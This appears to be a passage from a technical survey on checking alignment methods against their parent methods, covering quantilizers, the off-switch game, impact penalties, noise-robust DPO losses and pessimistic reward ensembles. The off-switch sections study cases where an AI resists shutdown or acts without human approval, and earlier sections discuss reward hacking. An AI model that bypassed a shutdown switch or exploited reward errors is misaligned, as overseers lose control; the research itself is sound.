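At the other end, $q=1$, the guarantee holds but the quantilizer does no better than imitation. Suppose estimated utility is spread evenly from 0 to 100 under the base distribution, and the hidden cost averages 0.5. The top fraction $q$ has an average estimate of $100-50q$, so its true average is guaranteed to be at least $100-50q-0.5/q$. This lower bound is 49.5 at $q=1$, 90 at $q=0.1$, 49.5 again at $q=0.01$, and below zero at $q=0.005$. Checking only the two ends would confirm that the method matches both parents but miss the range in which it is worth using.

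A KL penalty also keeps a policy near a reference, but it limits the average log ratio of their probabilities instead of the largest ratio. A policy can raise one answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. A quantilizer could do this only with $q$ at one in a million or less. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that this difference matters when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed (enormous errors are rare, but not rare enough to ignore). A policy can then get a very high reward from a few absurd answers while staying close to the reference.

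The bound can also weaken quickly when a quantilizer acts repeatedly. If it makes 100 independent choices with $q=0.9$, some sequences of actions become up to $(1/0.9)^{100}$, or about 38,000, times as likely as under the base distribution. At $q=1$ the factor is exactly 1, however many choices it makes. So a setting that looks close to imitation can have a much weaker guarantee than $q=1$ if the harm depends on the whole sequence. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

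Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a stated reward that differed from the true reward. In one task, the stated reward was for a hopping robot to lean forward, while the true reward counted forward movement and staying up. The reinforcement learning agent learned to lean forward and fall over. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better on the true reward than agents trained on the stated reward. The quantilizer with $q=0.01$ also did substantially better than imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Only one of those two, a pinball game, met the conditions for the theoretical guarantee.

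The imitator was a proper parent because Carey trained it with the same copying procedure on all the demonstrations. The reinforcement learners were a looser match for a quantilizer with $q$ near 0. They used different algorithms and could take actions that no demonstrator had taken, so their failure does not show what a quantilizer would do as $q$ approaches 0. Lowering $q$ also shrinks the training set. At $q=0.01$, about 38 of the 3,835 recorded hopping attempts remain. Training another imitator on 38 attempts chosen at random could separate the effect of choosing better examples from that of having fewer.

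### The off-switch game

In the methods above, a programmer switches the addition off by changing a number. In the off-switch game, the addition is a robot's uncertainty about what a person wants, and making the robot certain switches the addition off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the game to study when a robot would let a person turn it off. Many ordinary goals give a robot a reason to resist, since it cannot achieve them once it is off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their shutdown button being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

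The robot in the game wants to maximize the utility $U$ that its action has for a human, but it does not know $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a rational human lets it go ahead when $U$ is at least 0 and otherwise switches it off. Waiting therefore beats the robot's best immediate choice by

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

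Suppose $U$ is 3 or $-1$ with equal probability. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 1.5, because the human blocks the action when $U$ is $-1$, so $\Delta$ is 0.5. If the robot is certain that $U$ is 3, acting and waiting are both worth 3, so $\Delta$ is 0. If it is certain that $U$ is $-1$, waiting and switching itself off are both worth 0, so $\Delta$ is also 0.

When the robot is certain of $U$, it has the same incentives as an ordinary maximizer that knows its objective. The game contains no reward for obedience and no penalty for disabling the switch, so this match shows that the deference comes from uncertainty alone. $\Delta$ also approaches zero smoothly, falling from 0.5 to 0.1 and then 0.01 as the chance that $U$ is 3 rises from 50% to 90% and then 99%.

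All this assumes that the human judges rationally, which is a second setting that is easy to overlook. If the human tosses a coin, waiting in the even-odds example is worth 0.5 and acting is worth 1, so the robot should act, however uncertain it is about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake and lets the action go ahead with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\tau})$, where a larger $\tau$ means more errors. With $\tau=1$, $\Delta$ is 0.29 at even odds but $-0.14$ when the robot is certain that $U$ is 3, so at certainty the robot no longer ties with the maximizer and prefers to bypass the human. Their example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

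Much of the later debate concerns what happens when a robot reaches the off setting on its own, by learning until it is no longer uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes MIRI's objection to the research programme of Stuart Russell, one of the game's designers. The objection is that a robot that wants to satisfy human preferences can study people until it has learned all it can, and then has no reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a related limit. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about $U$, and a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

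The robot's loss of deference may be harmless if what it has learned is true, but it is a problem when the robot is certain and wrong. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the example of an AI convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. If the user asks for chocolate, the AI could attribute the request to a bias against admitting plain tastes. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the game, in which an AI serves a human whose reward function it has to infer.

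Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2-52\theta$. Only the human knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, which are equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus. The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing the human does can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the error occurs and $\theta$ is 1, the human loses 50. This lowers the expected result by 2.5, which is more than the human can gain in the other cases. Adding a shutdown command that the robot is free to ignore does not help. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the command, the human can secure an expected 0.9, but the loss returns if the faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the command works.

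This is a strong reply, because a shutdown button is meant for cases where the designers have made a mistake. The original theorem holds for a robot with correct beliefs about the human, so it doesn't cover a robot with a sign error in its objective.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that an assistant can prefer acting to asking even without a programming error. Suppose an assistant thinks that the value of a hotel booking to its user is equally likely to be anywhere from $-10$ to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5, because the user approves 90% of the time and the average value is then 45. If the user's answer misrepresents their preference with probability $\epsilon$, asking is worth $40.5-41\epsilon$, which is less than 40 once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. Even if the answer were always accurate, the assistant would book without asking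 if asking reduced the value by more than 0.5.

Neth also disputes the assumption that a robot will value information. The usual theorem covers agents that maximize expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to learn, because the evidence could be misleading. An agent that wants to hear the user's answer may still not want to be bound by it. With $\epsilon=0.02$, the assistant would book regardless of the user's answer.

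The human may also lack information that the robot has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) imagine an assistant that has obtained code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the older or newer kind. All four combinations are equally likely. Older code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and $-1$ on version 2.0, while newer code is worth $-5$ on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. If the assistant always waits for approval, the user's best plan is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs older code without asking and waits only with newer code, the average rises to 1.75. Under the best plan, then, the assistant acts half the time without letting the user switch it off, even though both are rational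 and want the same thing.

Garber and colleagues also did a reduction check, proving that their game reproduces the original result. If the assistant's observations add nothing to what the human already knows, always waiting is one of the best plans. Deference does not change steadily between this case and the opposite one, where the human's observations add nothing. Giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer *less*. A match with the original game is therefore weak evidence about games that differ from it only slightly.

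Other proposals do not rely on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) treats obedience to commands and keeping the off switch accessible as goals in their own right, and proves an exact result for a single step. It also shows that a method can make a system responsive to human control without producing a net benefit to humans, and the reverse. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses a suggestion by the researcher Paul Christiano that training could reward deference and penalize attempts to avoid shutdown. To switch off the addition in such a system, researchers would have to remove the goal of obedience or the rewards for deference, rather than make the system certain of its objective, and then see whether the deference disappears.

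### Impact penalties

An impact penalty discourages a system from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Turner and colleagues introduced a well-known version in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Besides its main reward $R$, the agent has a set of auxiliary reward functions, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best value it could still achieve on the $i$-th one after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The penalty compares these values with what they would be after a baseline action $a_0$, such as doing nothing. In the form described in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), with positive auxiliary rewards, the agent's new reward is

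$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)} .$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives back the main reward exactly. With a positive $\lambda$, even a harmless task can incur a penalty, because the absolute value counts gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose a robot has to unlock a storeroom for the staff, which harms nobody and is worth 1, and there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the robot does nothing. Unlocking the door leaves the first at 10 and raises the second to 16, because the robot could now use the things inside. The penalty is $\lambda\times 6/20$. With $\lambda=1$ the robot still gains 0.7 by unlocking the door, but with $\lambda=4$ it would lose 0.2, so it does nothing.

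The method penalizes changes in both directions by design. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, this helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. The auxiliary goals don't have to represent anything people care about. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method produced cautious and effective behaviour even with randomly generated goals. A penalty built from random goals is the same for a harmful change as for a harmless one of the same size.

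Researchers can create a trivial case in which the match should be exact by making every auxiliary reward constant. A reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$ whatever the agent does, so the penalty is zero for every action even at $\lambda=4$. If the program then behaves differently from its parent, it contains a mistake. The storeroom task instead measures how much useful work the penalty prevents.

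*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps adjusting $\lambda$ while the system runs to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. When a method does this, an adjustment can raise $\lambda$ from a starting value of zero, so researchers have to disable the adjustment as well as set $\lambda=0$ to switch the penalty off.

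## Proving the match on paper: preference losses for noisy labels

Once researchers know which setting should switch an addition off, they can substitute that value into the new method's formula and check whether the result is the parent's formula. For losses that correct for mislabelled preference pairs, this takes one line of algebra. A match proves less than it seems to, because two corrections that change DPO in opposite directions both reduce to DPO when switched off.

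### Two corrections for flipped labels

Suppose random errors flip each preference label with probability $\varepsilon<1/2$. Let $m=h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)$ be the *margin*, the amount by which DPO's implied reward favours the answer labelled as better. The DPO loss is $L(w,l)=-\log\sigma(m)$ on the pair as labelled and $L(l,w)=-\log\sigma(-m)$ with the answers swapped. The second minus the first is $m$. For example, at a margin of 2 the losses are 0.127 and 2.127.

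*Conservative DPO*, which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's designers, proposed in 2023, mixes the two:

$$L_{\mathrm{cons}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l)+\varepsilon\,L(l,w)=L(w,l)+\varepsilon m .$$

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives this loss from the probability of seeing the recorded label. With random flips at rate $\varepsilon$, that probability is $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\sigma(-m)$, and the natural loss is its negative logarithm. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the conservative loss is never below the natural loss. At a margin of $m=2$ and a flip rate of $\varepsilon=0.1$, the natural loss is 0.217 and the conservative loss is 0.327.

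Their own method, *robust DPO*, subtracts the swapped loss instead of adding it, and rescales the result:

$$L_{\mathrm{rob}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l)-\varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}=L(w,l)-\frac{\varepsilon m}{1-2\varepsilon} .$$

The subtraction makes the loss *unbiased*, which means that its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the correct label. To see this, let $A$ be the DPO loss on the correctly labelled pair and $B$ the loss on the same pair with its label flipped. The recorded label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so the average robust loss is

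$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)A-\varepsilon B}{1-2\varepsilon}+\varepsilon\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)B-\varepsilon A}{1-2\varepsilon}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,A=A .$$

The terms in $B$ cancel. For the conservative loss they add up, and the same calculation gives $A+2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(B-A)$, which is what plain DPO would give on average if the flip rate were $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. In effect, the conservative loss flips the labels a second time. A flip rate of 10% becomes 18%, and a rate of 40% becomes 48%, where the labels contain almost no information.

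The table gives the losses for a pair whose margin is 2 when the label is correct and $-2$ when it is flipped.

| Loss | $\varepsilon=0$ | $\varepsilon=0.1$, correct label | $\varepsilon=0.1$, flipped label | Average with 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.127 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.327 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.127 | 0.327 | 1.927 | 0.487 |
| Robust DPO | 0.127 | −0.123 | 2.377 | 0.127 |

On average, the conservative loss is further from the clean value of 0.127 than DPO with no correction. Chowdhury and colleagues found the same order when they trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with 40% of the training labels flipped, and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for robust DPO, which equalled the score for DPO trained on clean labels.

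The conservative loss can still help despite its bias. When Chowdhury and colleagues used the same corrections to train a reward model for ordinary RLHF, the scores were 0.78 with no correction, 0.87 with the conservative one and 0.94 with the robust one. The conservative loss may have helped by limiting overfitting. DPO's gradient raises the margin $m$ in proportion to $\sigma(-m)$, and the conservative loss subtracts $\varepsilon$ from this factor. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the factor reaches zero at a margin of 2.2 and is negative beyond that, which pulls larger margins back down. The robust loss adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the factor, or 0.125 at the same flip rate, so it keeps raising the margin however large the margin gets.

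### A check that both corrections pass

Both formulas equal $L(w,l)$ at $\varepsilon=0$. Checking this setting therefore confirms that each loss extends DPO, but it can't show which one someone has written down.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) confuses the robust and conservative losses. It cites Chowdhury and colleagues for robust DPO and uses their abbreviation, rDPO, but the formula it prints has a plus sign and no denominator, which makes it the conservative loss. The paper correctly adds that this formula reduces to DPO when no labels are flipped.

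The sign matters for one of the paper's theoretical results. The paper's method requires the margin to exceed a target that varies from pair to pair, and the paper shows that adjusting this target works like adjusting the flip rate $\varepsilon$ in the loss it calls rDPO. Raising the target increases the loss on a correctly ordered pair, as the conservative correction does. The robust correction lowers that loss, so with the actual robust formula the equivalent flip rate would have the opposite sign.

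It also affects how to read their experiments. In one, the method labelled rDPO raised a model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 54.3% to 65.2%. The code may have computed either loss, so a reader cannot tell from the formula which correction produced the gain. The choice can make a large difference. On a public dataset of conversations, Chowdhury and colleagues found that DPO improved a Llama 2 model's win rate by 46% over its starting point, robust DPO by 51%, and conservative DPO by only 39%.

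Researchers can avoid this mistake by testing a second point where they know the answer in advance, as long as the margin there is not zero. When the margin is zero, both losses equal $\log 2$, or 0.693, at every flip rate. The margin is zero at the start of training, when the policy is still identical to the reference, so a programmer who sets $\varepsilon=0.1$ and finds the expected loss of 0.693 on the first batch has not checked the sign.

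A better test checks whether robust DPO's loss, averaged over label flips, equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct label, as it is supposed to. At a margin of 2 and a flip rate of 10%, the test computes the robust loss for the correct label and for the flipped one, then weights them by 0.9 and 0.1. The result should be 0.127, while the conservative formula gives 0.487. The test needs no random flips and doesn't depend on anyone having copied the formula correctly. It also catches a missing denominator, which gives 0.102, though that error is less serious because it only rescales the loss and leaves the best policy unchanged.

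### Clean labels with the correction left on

The formulas above use $\varepsilon$ both for the true flip rate and for the rate the researcher assumes. In the trivial case the true rate is zero, but a researcher who doesn't know this may still assume 10%.

Suppose the true margin between two answers is 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the better answer 88% of the time, and the other 12% of choices are honest differences of opinion rather than flipped labels. With many comparisons of the same pair, we can calculate the margin that minimizes each loss.

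| Loss, with an assumed flip rate of 10% | Best margin, clean labels | Best margin, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (no correction) | 2.00 | 1.42 |
| Conservative DPO | 1.42 | 1.07 |
| Robust DPO | 3.71 | 2.00 |

Neither correction matches DPO on clean labels. Conservative DPO makes the policy too cautious, and robust DPO makes it overconfident because it corrects for flips that never happened. If people agree on the better answer at least 90% of the time, robust DPO with an assumed flip rate of 10% has no best margin between the two answers, so training keeps widening it.

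Assuming the wrong flip rate causes these mismatches, and they will affect anyone who uses such a correction on good data. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on held-out data.

### A separate flip probability for each pair

Real labelling errors are unlikely to be equally common everywhere, since a tired annotator will probably make more mistakes on two long answers than on two short ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore give every pair its own flip probability $\varepsilon_x$. A small classifier estimates it from features such as the length of the answers. The loss is

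$$L_{\mathrm{inst}}=-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-m)\big] .$$

If all pairs had the same flip probability, this would be the natural loss from which Chowdhury and colleagues derived the conservative one. Xu and colleagues prove the match with DPO through the gradient. Writing $p$ for $\sigma(m)$, they show that the gradient for each pair is the DPO gradient multiplied by

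$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p+\varepsilon_x} .$$

At $\varepsilon_x=0$ the factor is $p/p=1$, so the gradient equals DPO's at every margin. At $\varepsilon_x=0.5$ the factor is zero, and the pair has no influence. Above 0.5 the factor is negative, and training treats the label as reversed.

This loss fails the averaging test. With a margin of 2 and 10% flips, its average is 0.359 rather than 0.127. But Xu and colleagues claim that the loss has the same minimum as DPO on clean labels, not that it is unbiased, and at the correct flip probability its best margin is indeed 2.00. The second point to test therefore depends on what a method's designers claim.

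That promise requires correct flip probabilities. Xu and colleagues also prove that the classifier learns these probabilities, but only if the policy already predicts people's true preferences, so each result assumes what the other is meant to provide. If one answer wins 80% of recorded comparisons, people may really prefer it 80% of the time, or they may prefer it 88% of the time and have 10% of their labels flipped. The labels for that pair fit both explanations, so the classifier has to rely on patterns across pairs.

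Even though the gradients match exactly, the whole program may not match DPO. The classifier's output comes from a sigmoid function, which never reaches zero, so a programmer has to replace the output with zero to switch the correction off. The program also alternates between training the classifier and training the policy within each pass through the data. Unless the programmer disables this schedule too, the policy may get fewer updates than under DPO. The schedule can also greatly affect results, as in one test with 20% of labels flipped, where training the classifier first raised the win rate from 53% to 83%.

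Xu and colleagues also compared the methods with no added flips, using Pythia-1B, a small language model. On UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, their method had a win rate of 66.9%, against 67.0% for DPO. It picked the better of two answers 73.1% of the time, against 68.2% for DPO. Many of the paired answers in UltraFeedback are close in quality, so the method may have been correcting for ambiguity already in the data.

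On HH_Golden, a dataset where good and bad answers differ more clearly, robust DPO had a win rate of 77.3%, compared with 87.0% for DPO. If the assumed flip rate had been zero, the two methods would have been the same computation. If it was positive, the lower win rate fits the calculation above, because with labels this consistent, no margin would minimize robust DPO's loss.

The UltraFeedback results with and without added flips are hard to compare. For the runs with flips, Xu and colleagues removed close pairs, which cut the training set from about 61,100 pairs to 42,400. They also limited the classifier to length-based features. Going from 0% to 10% flips therefore changes the data and the method as well as the noise. With 40% of labels flipped, their method was still far more accurate than DPO trained on the same pairs (70.8% against 51.9%).

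### Preparing for the worst labels

Other methods avoid assuming a flip rate. They borrow the uncertainty set from robust planning and train the policy for the worst data in the set. One of these is DrDPO, which guards against every distribution within a certain KL divergence of the training data. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, give its loss as

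$$L_{\mathrm{Dr}}=\beta'\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(L/\beta')\big],$$

where $L$ is the DPO loss on a pair and the average runs over the data. The off setting is an infinitely large $\beta'$, at which the formula becomes the plain average. Suppose that there are two pairs, with losses of 0.127 and 2.127. Their average is 1.127, and the formula gives 1.132 at $\beta'=100$ and 1.561 at $\beta'=1$, because it puts extra weight on the pair with the higher loss.

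Reversing the sign of $\beta'$ gives 1.122 and 0.693 instead, because the extra weight now goes to the pair with the lower loss. Both versions approach DPO as $\beta'$ grows, so checking the limit cannot distinguish them. But they would treat flipped labels very differently, since a mislabelled pair tends to have a high loss once the policy ranks answers well. Here too, checking a second point, such as $\beta'=1$ on two pairs with known losses, exposes a wrong sign.

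Kim and colleagues argue that guarding against every change in the data is too cautious, because the prompts and answers are usually reliable and the uncertainty is in the preferences. Their own method, DPO-PRO, uses an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer the first answer. An imaginary opponent may move $q$ by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, without going below 0 or above 1, where $\rho$ is the radius of the uncertainty set. The opponent always moves it against the answer that the policy favours. As long as $q$ stays within those limits, the loss is

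$$L_{\mathrm{PRO}}=q\,L(1,2)+(1-q)\,L(2,1)+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|m| ,$$

where $L(1,2)$ is the DPO loss if the first answer is labelled as better, $L(2,1)$ is the loss if the second is, and $m$ is the margin between them.

The penalty is zero at $\rho=0$. It is also zero at any radius if $q$ is exactly 0 or 1, so Kim and colleagues can state that the method is identical to DPO on ordinary yes-or-no labels. This also limits the method. If someone flipped 40% of a set of yes-or-no labels, the penalty would still be zero, and DPO-PRO would offer no protection against the flipped labels.

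With estimates strictly between 0 and 1, DPO-PRO differs from DPO even if every estimate is correct. At $\rho=0.1$ and $q=0.9$, the best margin is 1.42, compared with 2.20 for DPO. At the same $\rho$, the best margin is zero for any $q$ between about 0.35 and 0.65, so the policy should treat the two answers as equally good. Like the robust planner, DPO-PRO trades a better result for protection that it may not need.

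### A large gap on supposedly clean data

Kim and colleagues tested these methods on a task from a maternal health programme that the nonprofit ARMMAN runs in India. Health workers can call only some of the enrolled mothers each week. A language model receives an instruction, such as prioritizing young and low-income mothers, and writes a reward function. A planning program then uses that function to choose whom to call. The simulation had 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week.

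For training, GPT-4o mini compared each pair of reward functions ten times, and the share of votes gave $q$. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with each method, using $\rho=0.1$ for DPO-PRO. GPT-4o mini also judged the results by comparing the calls that followed from each new reward function with those that followed from the reward function in the data. The scores are win rates in these comparisons.

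| Added label noise | DPO | DrDPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| 30% | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

With no added noise, DPO-PRO scores almost 20 percentage points below its parent, DPO. Its protection against noise could cause part of the gap, but it is difficult to say how much because the paper reports one number for each method, with no count of random seeds and no error bars. More surprisingly, DPO-PRO's score rose by 29 points after the researchers made the labels worse. Protection against noise can explain a smaller drop than DPO's, but not an increase.

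Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with a smaller model, Phi-3 Mini, in a companion paper, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*. Without added noise, the win rates were 15.4% for DPO, 15.9% for DrDPO and 17.7% for DPO-PRO at the same radius, which reverses the order. They warn that the "noiseless" setting may not be clean, because the judge's original labels were "already highly noisy". They also suggest that added noise can make a model less likely to fit accidental patterns in the data.

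The Llama 3 result therefore doesn't properly test the trivial case, where the labels are accurate. If the original labels contained many errors, DPO-PRO had something to correct and still did worse than DPO, which counts against it on that task.

UltraFeedback allows a better comparison, because Kim and colleagues tried three radii and used a reward model to define the true preferences, so the estimates of $q$ were exact when they added no noise. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, DPO-PRO's win rate was 40.3% at $\rho=0.1$, 41.7% at 0.03 and 43.2% at 0.008, against 43.8% for DPO. The win rate approaches DPO's as the radius shrinks, as it should if the two methods match at $\rho=0$. With the reward model as the judge, the rates were 27.2%, 31.3% and 32.6%, against 29.8% for DPO. On this measure DPO-PRO beats DPO at the two smaller radii, so its win rate would have to fall again to match DPO's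 at $\rho=0$.

That may well happen, because the penalty scales with the square root of the radius. Cutting $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.008 makes the penalty only 3.5 times smaller. Cutting $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.00001 would make it 100 times smaller, and a run at that radius should come close to DPO on both measures.

The parent method also needs a precise definition. At $\rho=0$, the DPO-PRO loss is DPO trained on the estimates $q$, whereas standard DPO uses a single label for each pair. The two losses agree on average if those labels are random draws from $q$, but not if they are majority votes. With $q=0.9$, the loss on the estimates is lowest at a margin of 2.2, while a majority vote always favours the same answer, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Comparing DPO-PRO with DPO trained on majority votes would therefore mix the effect of the penalty with the effect of using estimates,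 and only a run of DPO-PRO at $\rho=0$ could separate them.

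## Proving the match on paper: penalties for uncertain rewards

The variance penalty from the opening example is one of three rules that Coste and colleagues tried for combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ that several reward models give to an answer:

$$R_{\mathrm{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\min}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\mathrm{var}}=R_{\mathrm{mean}}-\lambda V,$$

where $V$ is the variance of the scores. The mean gives little protection against one model that badly overrates an answer. The minimum works as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it, but has no parameter that could switch it off. In one experiment, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels and then used each rule to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. They judged the picks with a larger reward model that stood in for human opinion. With the mean, quality eventually fell as the number of answers grew,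 while with the other two rules it did not.

Setting $\lambda=0$ turns the variance rule into the mean. Hahami and colleagues derived a single formula that connects both to the minimum. Checking this formula at both ends of its range reveals a fault in the variance penalty that the check at $\lambda=0$ misses.

### An opponent who pays to lower the reward

Hahami and colleagues treat the reward for an answer as uncertain, with a probability distribution $p$. For an ensemble, $p$ gives each model's score a probability of $1/k$. An imaginary opponent may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$ to make the average reward as low as possible, but has to pay $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

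$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

The solution takes the same steps as the optimal policy in RLHF. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)=\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],\qquad Q^*(r)=\frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]} .$$

The first term on the right is zero when $Q=Q^*$ and positive otherwise, so

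$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty for changing $p$ keeps $Q^*$ close to $p$, so the formula approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the penalty almost disappears. The opponent then puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score, and the formula approaches the minimum. If $m$ of the $k$ models share the lowest score, the result is about $\beta\log(k/m)$ above it, and this gap shrinks to 0 as $\beta$ does.

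The variance penalty appears when $p$ is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. In that case $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]=\exp(-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/2\beta^2)$, and therefore

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This is the variance rule with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. For other distributions, the rule gives only the first terms of a series, and the omitted terms grow quickly as $\beta$ shrinks.

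### Ten reward models, two of which object

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and the other two give it $-1$. The mean is 0.6. Hahami and colleagues estimate the variance by dividing by $k-1 = 9$, which gives 0.71.

| $\beta$ | Weight on the two low scores | Exact formula | Variance formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 23% | 0.57 | 0.56 |
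| 1 | 65% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | −0.84 | −2.96 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | −1 | minus infinity |

At $\beta=1$, for example, the opponent raises the weight of the two low scores from 20% to 65%. This lowers the average reward to $-0.30$, and the opponent's penalty adds 0.47, for a total of about 0.18.

At $\beta=0.1$ the variance formula gives the first answer a score of $-2.96$, although the ten models' scores all lie between $-1$ and 1. No weighting of those scores can average $-2.96$, so the penalty no longer corresponds to any opponent. The variance formula can also reverse a unanimous judgment. If all ten models give a second answer $-2$, its variance is zero, so it keeps that score and beats the first answer, even though every model prefers the first. The exact formula cannot do this, because its score rises whenever any model's score rises.

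Both formulas match the mean when $\beta$ is very large, and at $\beta=10$ they still differ by less than 0.01. As $\beta$ shrinks, only the exact formula approaches the minimum, so someone who checked only large values would wrongly conclude that the formulas were interchangeable.

As with DrDPO, a formula with the wrong sign would pass the check against the mean. Hahami and colleagues derive an optimistic formula, $+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, from a Bayesian argument in which nobody tries to lower the reward. It approaches the mean for large $\beta$, but gives 0.81 at $\beta=1$ and approaches the *highest* score as $\beta$ shrinks. A programmer who mixed up the signs would reward disagreement instead of penalizing it. Calculating the score for these ten models at $\beta=1$ would reveal the mistake.

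The same calculation also shows a smaller discrepancy in how the variance is computed. Coste and colleagues divide by $k$, which gives $-2.6$ at $\beta=0.1$, while dividing by $k-1$ gives $-2.96$. With five models, dividing by $k-1$ makes the penalty 25% larger, so a $\lambda$ tuned with one convention is wrong for the other.

Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, despite its fault, because the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. With five models, even the estimated variance has a typical error of 71%, and the finer details that the exact formula uses are harder still to estimate. Their recommendation is sensible when $\beta$ is large. When $\beta$ is small, a simple safeguard is to compare the penalized score with the lowest score in the ensemble and distrust the approximation if the penalized score is lower.

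### Switching off the pessimism alone

Hahami and colleagues deliberately use $\beta$ both to scale the opponent's penalty and as the weight of the KL penalty in RLHF. This gives $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$ without any tuning, but it means the pessimism can't be switched off separately. Raising $\beta$ until the pessimism vanishes also makes the KL penalty so large that the policy stays at the reference. The method therefore can't be reduced to its natural parent, RLHF on the mean score with an ordinary KL penalty.

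The tied rule also requires a very large variance penalty when the KL weight $\beta$ is small. Coste and colleagues trained policies with a KL weight of 0.01 and a variance penalty of $\lambda=0.1$. At that KL weight, the tied rule would set $\lambda$ to 50, 500 times as large. They also found that a small KL weight worked well with the variance penalty. Without the variance penalty, the KL penalty had to be 20 times larger to prevent the same decline in quality, and at that size it reduced performance.

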